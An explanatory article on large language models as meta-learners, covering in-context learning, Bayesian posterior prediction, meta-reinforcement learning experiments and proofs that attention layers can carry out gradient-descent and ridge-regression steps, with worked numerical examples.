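# Large language models as meta-learners: learning inside the forward pass and what it means for imitation learning

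## In-context learning, meta-learning and imitation learning explained

A language model learns in context when it gets better at a task because of information in its input, while the model itself stays the same. Someone who pastes a few worked examples of an unfamiliar puzzle into a chatbot will often get a better answer than someone who only describes the puzzle, although both use the same network. One explanation is that training on a very large amount of text has given these networks a learning procedure of their own, which starts afresh on every input. That training consists of copying what people wrote. If a model trained this way can learn from examples, it may also be able to learn from trial and feedback, and it then matters how far such learning can go before someone has to train the model again.

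### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text through a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of about 0.7 words per token for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

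Pretraining sets the weights. The network processes passages from web pages and books, and at each position it incurs a penalty, the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. GPT-3 went through 300 billion tokens in this way. The basic method for reducing the loss is gradient descent:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

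which repeatedly moves the weights $\theta$ by a small step, scaled by $\eta$, in the direction that most reduces the loss $L$.

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so a user's prompt doesn't change any of GPT-3's 175 billion weights. The prompt changes only the activations, the temporary values that the network computes from the current input.

One run of the network from input to prediction is a forward pass. Almost all large language models are transformers, and in a transformer each token starts the pass as a list of numbers, a vector, that encodes the token and its place in the text. In GPT-3 the vector has 12,288 entries and goes through 96 layers. Each layer adds two corrections to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different symbols, as

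$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. The attention part scores the current position and all earlier ones for relevance and adds a blend of their contents, in proportion to the scores. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately, without regard to the others. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

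*Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) points out that attention is the only part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Any information a model gets from the examples in its prompt must therefore pass through attention, and it must be stored in activations, since nothing else changes during the forward pass.

### A rule in the prompt

Suppose the input consists of these three lines:

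> tingmee = meeting
> dengar = garden
> dowwin =

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 10,000 puzzles in which the front of a word had been moved to the back, as in "dowwin" for "window", and the model had to recover the original word. With an instruction and no examples, it solved under 4% of them. One example raised that to about 22%, and a hundred examples to about 38%, with no change to the model's weights. When the task was to remove stray punctuation from a word, accuracy rose from 8% with no examples to 67% with a hundred. On words spelled backwards, accuracy stayed below 1% however many examples the model was given.

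Brown and colleagues used an existing term, meta-learning, or learning to learn, for a process with two loops. In the slow outer loop, pretraining changes the weights and builds a broad stock of skills. In the fast inner loop, which runs within the forward pass on each sequence, the model uses those skills to adapt to the task or recognise it. They called the inner loop "in-context learning". They also found that larger models gained more from each added example, which they took as a hint that larger models are better meta-learners.

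The phrase "adapt to or recognise" covers two competing explanations, and Brown and colleagues deliberately did not choose between them. A model might work out the letter rule from the examples, which is task learning. Or the examples might only indicate which task from pretraining the user has in mind, which is task recognition. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum between the two and guessed that unscrambling words and using invented ones were near the learning end, while the ability to translate had to come from pretraining. The invented words show how hard it is to place a task on this spectrum. Told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." The word was new to the model, but everything else the sentence needed, such as the fact that people own instruments and give them away, came from pretraining.

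Most authors label the loops as the GPT-3 paper does, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the labels. It treats the pretrained model as the inner loop, with the examples in the prompt guiding the outer one.

The inner procedure need not resemble the outer one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the inner procedure may have a different learning rate, a different way of updating and different built-in preferences among hypotheses. Training a network by gradient descent is therefore not by itself a reason to expect gradient descent inside it. AI safety researchers use the term mesa-optimisation for cases where a trained network runs its own optimisation process when in use.

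### Copying an expert, earning a reward

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what a demonstrator does. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the demonstrations are pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the expert took in it, and training minimises a loss that *LM-GRASP* (2026) gives as

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of demonstrations and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action $a$ in situation $s$. If the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, this is the pretraining loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) makes the equivalence explicit, so "imitation learning" describes pretraining exactly, with the people who wrote the text as the demonstrators.

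A well-known weakness of cloning is that a small mistake takes the copy into situations the expert's data seldom covers, where it makes larger mistakes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. Language models can accumulate errors in the same way over a long text, and researchers disagree on how much of this comes from the objective and how much from imperfect training.

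Reinforcement learning (RL) works without a demonstrator. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as trial and error in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to collect more reward in the long run. The reward measures how well the chosen action turned out, but not how the alternatives would have done. The agent has to try them to find out, and each time it tries something new, it gives up a chance to do what already works.

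*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) as learning the algorithm that turns experience into a policy, whereas ordinary RL learns the policy itself. One example in the survey is a robot cook. An engineer could train the robot in one kitchen and fine-tune it in the customer's. Meta-RL would instead train it across many kitchens, with the aim that it quickly learns its way around a new one, including where to look for the pots. This requires far more training data, and the robot may do badly in a kitchen unlike any it trained in.

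Two groups built such learners in 2016, both using recurrent networks, which process input step by step and carry a set of activations, the hidden state, from one step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) fed the network its latest observation, action and reward, along with a flag for the end of an episode. They kept the hidden state between episodes of the same task and reset it for each new task. An ordinary RL algorithm tuned the weights to maximise the total reward over the whole series of episodes. To do well, the network had to use early episodes to identify the task.

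Their simplest test was the bandit problem, a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where the player must divide a fixed number of pulls between finding the best machine and playing it. With five machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 78.7 times on average. Random play won 49.9 times, and the Gittins index, a strategy proved optimal for a closely related version of the problem, won 78.3. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network fell behind Gittins, winning 438.9 times against 463.7. To test whether the architecture was at fault, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy recorded games of the Gittins strategy. It then matched Gittins on new bandits. Imitation learning alone had produced a network that explores and adapts, but the demonstrator was itself an excellent learner, recorded while it was learning, and all the tasks came from one narrow family.

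In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested whether a network could learn new tasks with its weights fixed. They trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then fixed its weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave it 300 new bandits. Averaged over the best five of a hundred training runs, it did better than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but worse than the Gittins index. When they removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance. The improvement within each game therefore depended on reward information flowing through the activations. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, Sepp Hochreiter and others had shown the same effect in 2001 for a network that received correct answers instead of rewards.

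Moeini and colleagues use the term in-context reinforcement learning for this behaviour, in which a model with fixed weights gets more reward as past attempts and their outcomes build up in its input. They add that the early agents did well only on tasks similar to those in training. One hypothesis is that the networks identified the most similar familiar task and acted as they would on that task. This again raises the question of whether a model is recognising a task or learning a new one, this time in a setting with rewards.

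Brown and colleagues described RL² as the method structurally most similar to their own, which fills a prompt with examples. The outer loops differ. Duan's and Wang's networks received rewards during training, whereas a language model in pretraining only predicts text that others wrote. Any rewards in that text are ones it describes, in stories, game records and bug reports.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

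The debate over language models as learners turns on three claims.

1. The forward pass runs a learning algorithm. In the most discussed version, which *Context Collapse* (2026) counts among the two main theoretical accounts of in-context learning, the network internally performs updates analogous to gradient descent.
2. Pretraining on human text amounts to imitation learning plus meta-RL: by copying people who try, fail and correct themselves, the model acquires their way of learning as well as their knowledge.
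3. What pretraining has instilled determines what a model can pick up during use, when its weights no longer change.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A network might fit a line to the pairs of numbers in its prompt, which is a learning algorithm by anyone's standard, without using any reward. Another might respond to feedback much as people do, but adapt through reasoning that it writes out and then takes in again as input, rather than within a single forward pass. Both descriptions might be correct while the practical limits come from the length of the input or from post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). Or both descriptions might be wrong and pretraining might still set the limits, if a model could only choose among tasks it already knew.

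No single type of study covers all of this. A proof can establish that some setting of the weights makes a transformer carry out a learning step, but training may never reach that setting. Experiments that train small transformers from scratch on artificial problems show what training does produce, but only under the conditions the experimenter chose. Tests of pretrained language models involve the systems people use, but several different mechanisms can produce the same score. Interpretability research, which examines a network's internal parts, can trace a mechanism at work, but a mechanism that explains a simple task in one model may explain little about a hard task in another.

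Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the theoretical papers behind the gradient-descent account relied on hand-constructed weights with properties that real language models lack. They added that the supporting experiments used models trained explicitly for in-context learning, whereas in a language model the ability emerges from ordinary text prediction. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, still place in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain with a single theory.

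## Why training on prediction can produce a learner

Pretraining only penalises a network for predicting the next token poorly, so it isn't obvious why it should produce a network that can learn from examples. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave an explanation that doesn't depend on attention layers or any other detail of the network. If the training sequences come from many different unlabelled tasks, the best possible predictor has to infer the task from the sequence so far.

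### From log loss to posterior prediction

Suppose a computer picks a task $\theta$ at random, with probability $P(\theta)$. The task might be a coin with a particular bias, or the subject and style of a document. The computer then generates a sequence $x = x_1, \dots, x_T$ from that task and shows the network the sequence but never $\theta$. At each position the network puts a probability $\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ on the item that comes next, where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$, and incurs the usual pretraining loss, $-\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Added up over the sequence and averaged over tasks, the loss is

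$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,\big[-\log \pi(x)\big] = -\sum_x P(x) \log \pi(x)$$

Here $P(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the sequence for someone who doesn't know the task. The last expression is a cross-entropy, and a cross-entropy is smallest when $\pi$ equals $P$. Dividing the probability of the sequence up to $x_t$ by the probability of the sequence before it gives the best forecast for each single item:

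$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The factor $P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$ is the forecast of someone who knew the task was $\theta$. The factor $P(\theta \mid x_{<t})$ is the posterior, the probability of that task given the items so far, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $P(\theta)\,P(x_{<t} \mid \theta)$. The optimal predictor therefore averages the forecasts for all the tasks, weighting each by its task's posterior probability. In this averaging, called posterior prediction, the weights start at the prior $P(\theta)$, which is how common each task was in training, and each new item shifts weight towards the tasks that made it likely. A network that matched this predictor would have to adapt to the current task as it read, with its parameters fixed.

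The formula also limits how much extra loss the predictor can incur by not knowing the task. $P(x)$ is a sum that includes the term $P(\theta^*)P(x \mid \theta^*)$ for the true task $\theta^*$, so the predictor's total loss exceeds that of an expert who knew $\theta^*$ from the start by at most $-\log P(\theta^*)$. For a task that makes up a thousandth of the training mixture, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence.

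Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, conclude that some in-context learning is mathematically inevitable in any architecture that predicts such data well. This result depends on the data. If every sequence came from the same biased coin, the weights could store the bias, and earlier tosses would not help predict the next one.

Ortega and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited memory can meta-learn from one endless stream of data, even if nobody divides it into tasks. The predictor keeps returning to the same memory state, which in effect cuts the stream into separate sequences. The designer then has little control over what the predictor learns to learn, which they describe as an open problem in AI safety.

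### The coin, worked through

Let each training sequence be a run of tosses of one coin whose probability of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads and one tail, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. The probability that the next toss is heads is the average of $\theta$ under that posterior:

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^3 (1-\theta)\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\, d\theta} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{2}{3}$$

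After $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails, the answer is $(n_H+1)/(n_H+n_T+2)$, which here is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. This is closer to one half than the observed frequency of three quarters is, because four tosses are weak evidence.

The order of the tosses doesn't affect the prediction. The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, meaning they contain everything from the past tosses that is useful for predicting the next one. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 different pairs of counts. A network that has learned this task can keep two running totals and turn them into a fraction, without representing a distribution over biases or calculating an integral.

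Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 20 units on sequences of ten coin tosses and plotted its hidden state along the two directions in which it varied most. The states formed a lattice that closely resembled the diagram of an exact counter, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads.

A predictor that is best on average can still do badly on a particular coin. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on coins with evenly spaced biases and then tested them on a fair one. Before the first toss, the best forecast is one half, which is exactly right for a fair coin. The first toss makes a biased coin seem more likely, so the loss rises before it falls. The transformers' loss followed the calculated curve, including the initial rise. With many coins, the average excess loss after $\ell$ tosses approached $1/(2\ell)$.

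### Trained networks beside exact Bayesian agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent networks with exact Bayesian agents on 14 small tasks. Ten were prediction tasks, with coins, three-sided dice and random numbers, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian agents. Runs that began with different random weights differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

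Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They fitted a small network to translate the trained network's state into the exact agent's state. When the exact agent started from the translated state, its output matched the trained network's with very little error. Translation in the other direction was less reliable, and on some tasks the trained network gave the wrong output when started from a translated state. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, an exact counter reaches the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may reach two different states because training doesn't reward it for discarding the order.

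The states of untrained networks often translated just as well, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state for each input history. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

### Documents with hidden topics

In these experiments the test sequences came from the same source as the training sequences. A prompt made of examples, however, looks unlike most documents. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and seldom from a nationality to another person's name, but GPT-3 still gives "Polish" the highest probability.

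Xie and colleagues modelled pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Every document has a hidden concept $\theta$, roughly its topic and format, which fixes the probabilities of the moves. To continue a document well, a network has to infer its concept. A prompt is then a series of $n$ short examples, generated independently under one shared concept $\theta^*$ and separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The evidence for a rival concept relative to the true one is

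$$\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)} = e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$$

where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the forecast comes to rest on $\theta^*$ alone. The unnatural joins between examples are what make this hard to prove, since they can count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor reaches the lowest possible error, in the limit of many examples, if each example contributes more information in favour of $\theta^*$ than the join can cancel. Longer examples help, because each still has only one join.

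The proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the true concept, $\theta^*$, is one of the pretraining concepts. Delimiters must come from their own hidden states and must not be much more likely under one concept than under another. Each example must begin roughly the way text begins after a delimiter in pretraining, and every transition between hidden states must have nonzero probability under $\theta^*$.

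To see whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each in the prompt, a 4-layer transformer gave the right answer 60% of the time, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. A recurrent network reached 96%, perhaps because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model. In-context learning failed when the training documents all had the same concept, when they contained every possible transition but in random order, and when the prompts came from five new concepts.

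Choosing among five known concepts is task recognition. Estimating a coin's bias looks more like task learning, since the exact value may never have appeared in training. The same formula covers both cases, but the prior is spread over a few separate tasks in the first and over a continuous range in the second. So finding that a model behaves like a Bayesian predictor doesn't show which of the two it is doing.

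### Paying for inference in advance

For most realistic collections of tasks, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because the sum over tasks is too large. Training doesn't require computing it. In the coin data, two thirds of the sequences that begin with three heads and a tail, in any order, continue with heads. As Ortega and colleagues put it, Bayes' rule has already filtered the samples, so the network only has to fit their frequencies, which is a curve-fitting problem.

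Statisticians call this amortisation. Training takes a lot of computation, but it happens once, and every later inference takes only a forward pass. Mikulik and colleagues trained their prediction networks for 10 million steps, although two counters would have been enough for the coin. Amortisation is more useful where exact methods are slow. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes work by Reuter and colleagues, whose transformers often came close to the results of computationally intensive sampling methods on several statistical models. A network's amortised inferences are only dependable on inputs like those in training. Ortega and colleagues warn that even on sequences longer than those in training, performance depends on how well the network generalises.

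### Bayesian inference or gradient descent?

The gradient-descent account of in-context learning can seem to be a rival to all this. The two often answer different questions, and the coin is small enough to show how. Let $p$ be the current forecast of heads after $n$ tosses, and let $x$ be 1 if the next toss is heads and 0 if it is tails. The exact Bayesian forecast then changes by

$$p \leftarrow p + \frac{1}{n+3}\,(x - p)$$

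which is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-p)^2$, with a step size of $1/(n+3)$. After three heads and a tail, another head moves the forecast from 2/3 to 5/7, exactly as the counting rule does. A network could store two totals or repeatedly nudge one estimate, and its outputs would be the same.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the computational and algorithmic levels. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, and the algorithmic level concerns the process that approximates that solution. Behaviour that fits Bayes' rule is evidence about the computational level, but it doesn't show that anything inside the system applies the rule.

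The overlap between Bayesian inference and gradient descent extends beyond coins. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) notes that in conjugate models, which include this coin, Bayes' rule coincides with a single step of natural-gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step by how much it changes the predicted distribution. In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) constructed transformers that use gradient descent to approximate the mean and variance of the posterior prediction in Gaussian process regression, a flexible kind of curve fitting. The two accounts disagree only when the descent stops short of the posterior, for instance because the network has too few layers, and experiments can distinguish them in those cases.

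### What the argument leaves open

The derivation describes the predictor with the lowest possible loss, but a real training run may not find it. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training does. The network may have too little memory, or the optimiser may stop early. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the error of an in-context learner into two parts. The first is the gap between the trained model and the Bayesian optimum, which the paper bounds for a simplified transformer in terms of the number and length of the pretraining prompts. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. Overall loss is also an incomplete measure of in-context learning. Xie and colleagues' 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same validation loss but differed by a few points in accuracy on prompts, and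 reordering the same four examples could change a smaller model's accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out a further difficulty with real text. Nobody knows the true posterior, so a match with it is hard to tell from a good heuristic. This is why so much of the evidence comes from artificial data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), for example, uses sources whose exact posterior prediction can be computed after every token, and tests whether a transformer's loss and its response to controlled changes can both be predicted from it. Tests of whether pretrained language models are Bayesian have to be less direct. The derivation also assumes that the predictor only observes, whereas a model that acts must not treat its own past actions as evidence about the task.

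Even a perfect Bayesian predictor is limited by its prior. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods, so a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains, and the bound of $-\log P(\theta^*)$ becomes infinite. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a subtler limit. They trained networks on coins of every bias, then looked for a prefix that would prepare them for a coin whose bias was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Both biases were in the training range, but no prefix they tried gave optimal predictions, even when they used optimised vectors that correspond to no real token. Changing the network's weights did work. The prefixes fell short because observed tosses concentrate belief around one bias, while this task requires belief to be split between two.

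It is much harder to say which tasks have zero weight for a language model, because nobody can list the tasks in its training text. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might combine separate parts, such as a meaning and a format. If so, a model could handle a pairing it had never seen. A trained network also only approximates the Bayesian predictor for its training data. Experiments that vary the number of training tasks show when small transformers go beyond their training data.

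## Proofs that a transformer layer can carry out a learning step

The best predictor of mixed tasks has to learn from its input, but that doesn't show how a transformer could do so. Since 2022, several groups have chosen a transformer's weights by hand and proved that its forward pass runs a known learning algorithm on the examples in the prompt. Most of the proofs use linear regression, which fits a line or plane to pairs of inputs and answers, because its algorithms are simple enough to write out in full. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction that needs only one attention layer.

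### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, followed by a test input $x_{\text{test}}$ without an answer. A linear model predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$, and its squared error on the examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, starting from $W_0$, changes the weights by

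$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,x_i^\top$$

The term in brackets is the residual, the part of the answer that the model doesn't yet predict. The step therefore changes the prediction for the test input by

$$\Delta W x_{\text{test}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{test}})$$

Here $x_i^\top x_{\text{test}}$ is a dot product, a number that measures how well two vectors line up. The change in the prediction is a sum of residuals, each weighted by the dot product of its input and the test input.

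An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It multiplies the vector of each token by three matrices, $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$, to produce a key $k$, a query $q$ and a value $v$. To update position $j$, it takes the dot product of $q_j$ with every key and uses the results to weight the values. Standard attention first passes the dot products through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and scales them to sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left the softmax out, which gives linear self-attention:

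$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $P$ is a further matrix, the projection. To match this to the gradient step, they put each input and its answer into one token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and chose

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

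With these matrices, keys and queries copy the $x$ part of a token and drop the $y$ part. The value is $(0,\; W_0x_i - y_i)$, which is the residual with its sign reversed. The layer then performs

$$(x_j,\; y_j) \leftarrow (x_j,\; y_j - \Delta W x_j)$$

The layer leaves each input $x$ unchanged and subtracts $\Delta W x$ from its answer, where $\Delta W$ is the change that one gradient step makes to the initial weights $W_0$. The test token starts with $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$ in place of an answer and ends with $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$. The network's output matrix can multiply this by $-1$ to give the prediction of a model after one gradient step.

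### The same calculation with numbers

Let the examples be $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, so that the rule is to double the input. The starting weight is 0, the step size is 0.2 and the test input is 3. The gradient at weight 0 is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-2)\times 1 + (0-4)\times 2\big] = -5$$

so gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ and predicts 3. The attention layer multiplies the test input by each example's input, giving 3 and 6, and uses these numbers to weight the answers:

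$$0.1 \times (2\times 3 + 4\times 6) = 3$$

The factor 0.1 is the step size divided by the number of examples.

The layer got this result without first computing the weight 1, because it updates the data rather than a model. After the first layer, the two examples are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, since a weight of 1 accounts for half of each answer. A second layer with the same matrices uses these remainders to add $0.1 \times (1\times 3 + 2\times 6) = 1.5$, which brings the prediction to 4.5. A second step of gradient descent gives the same prediction, with a weight of 1.5. The true answer is 6, and each further layer halves the remaining gap.

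Regrouping the sum in the attention formula gives $\sum_i v_i(k_i^\top q_j) = (\sum_i v_ik_i^\top)\,q_j$, so the context builds a matrix that acts on the query as ordinary weights would. In the example, apart from the reversed sign, this matrix is $0.1\times(2\times 1 + 4\times 2) = 1$, the weight that gradient descent found. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that generate their own temporary "fast weights", and in 2021 Schlag and colleagues showed that linear self-attention is equivalent to such networks. Von Oswald and colleagues built on both and present their result as one concrete form of mesa-optimisation.

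The construction has two requirements that a language model doesn't obviously meet. First, the test token must not contribute a key and value of its own. In the second layer of the example, it holds $-3$ where an answer should be, and if the layer treated it as a third example, the prediction would drop to 1.8. Second, each example's input and answer must share a token, but text puts a question and its answer in different tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a preceding attention layer can copy each answer into the token of its input, provided the tokens carry information about their position. The restriction to straight lines is easier to remove. If a feed-forward layer first turns $x$ into a set of features $m(x)$, the attention layer takes a gradient step for a linear model of those features. With $x$ and $x^2$ as features, for example, the layer would fit a parabola.

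### Other algorithms, and a choice between them

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) developed a construction in parallel that keeps the softmax and feed-forward layers and gives inputs and answers separate tokens. They proved that a single transformer layer can perform any of four basic operations: copying part of one token's vector into a later token, multiplying two matrices stored in a vector, dividing, and applying a fixed linear map. They then chained these operations to carry out a gradient step on one example. For inputs with $d$ entries, this step requires a fixed number of layers and vectors of width proportional to $d$.

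Their second program doesn't use gradient descent. Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, and it has an exact solution:

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ lists the answers. The matrix inverse is the difficult part. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse when one more example arrives, using only multiplications and one division by a number. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out such an update, again in a fixed number of layers, but with a width proportional to $d^2$ because it must store a $d \times d$ matrix. When the inputs are single numbers, the inverse is a division. For a penalty of 1, the example $(1,2)$ gives a weight of $2/(1+1) = 1$. Adding $(2,4)$ gives $10/(1+5) \approx 1.67$, which predicts 5 for the test input 3. This algorithm goes through each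 example once, whereas gradient descent keeps returning to the same examples.

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended these proofs to Lasso (a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero), logistic regression for yes-or-no answers, and gradient descent on small two-layer networks. For a broad class of smooth convex losses, they built transformers with $L+1$ layers that approximate $L$ gradient steps, with an error that grows only in proportion to $L$. Their attention layers replace the softmax with the simpler ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero.

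They also built transformers that choose an algorithm to suit the prompt. In ridge regression, noisy answers need a larger penalty than clean ones, so one construction fits the model with several penalties on some of the examples, tests each fit on the rest, and predicts with the best one. When noise levels vary between prompts, this is nearly as accurate as the Bayes-optimal predictor. Another construction checks the answers first, then uses logistic regression if they are all 0 or 1 and linear regression otherwise. A fixed set of weights can therefore identify the type of problem and then learn the particular rule, which makes it harder to treat task recognition and task learning as alternatives.

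### The best possible single layer

In 2023 several groups asked which weights are best for a single layer of linear attention, and whether training reaches them.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, considered training on an endless supply of random regression problems. Each has its own true weights, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the layer sees $n$ examples and predicts the answer to one more input. They proved that the lowest possible average squared error belongs to a layer that takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, starting from zero. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance $\lambda_i$ along the $i$-th of their main directions,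 the best step size in that direction is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

This approaches $1/\lambda_i$ as the number of examples grows. With few examples, the second term shortens every step, which helps prevent overfitting.

A plain gradient step distorts the answer when inputs vary more in one direction than in another, so it helps to use a different step size for each direction. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out that with many examples, one plain step from zero gives the true weights multiplied by the input variances. If the true weights are $(1,1)$ and the variances are 1 and 4, a step of size 1 gives $(1,4)$. Dividing each component by its variance restores $(1,1)$.

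The loss of even one linear attention layer is non-convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a poor solution during training. Zhang and colleagues also proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum from a suitable random starting point. At about the same time, Mahankali and colleagues characterised the best single layer for a different distribution of data, as Ahn and colleagues note.

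These layers are best on average over the training problems, but not necessarily good on every prompt. For two examples with one standard normal input each, the formula gives a step size of 0.5. That step overshoots on $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, giving a weight of 2.5 and a prediction of 7.5, because inputs of 1 and 2 are larger than usual for that distribution.

A change in the scale of the inputs causes more serious trouble. Suppose the examples were $(2,4)$ and $(4,8)$, which follow the same doubling rule, and the step size stayed at 0.2. The layer would now predict

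$$0.1 \times (4\times 6 + 8 \times 12) = 12$$

This is as far from the true answer of 6 as the starting guess of 0 was. Zhang and colleagues proved that the trained layer tolerates several kinds of change between training and use, but not a change in the distribution of inputs. Training a single linear layer on prompts with many different input distributions didn't solve the problem, because the step size is part of the weights and the layer can't adjust it to the prompt.

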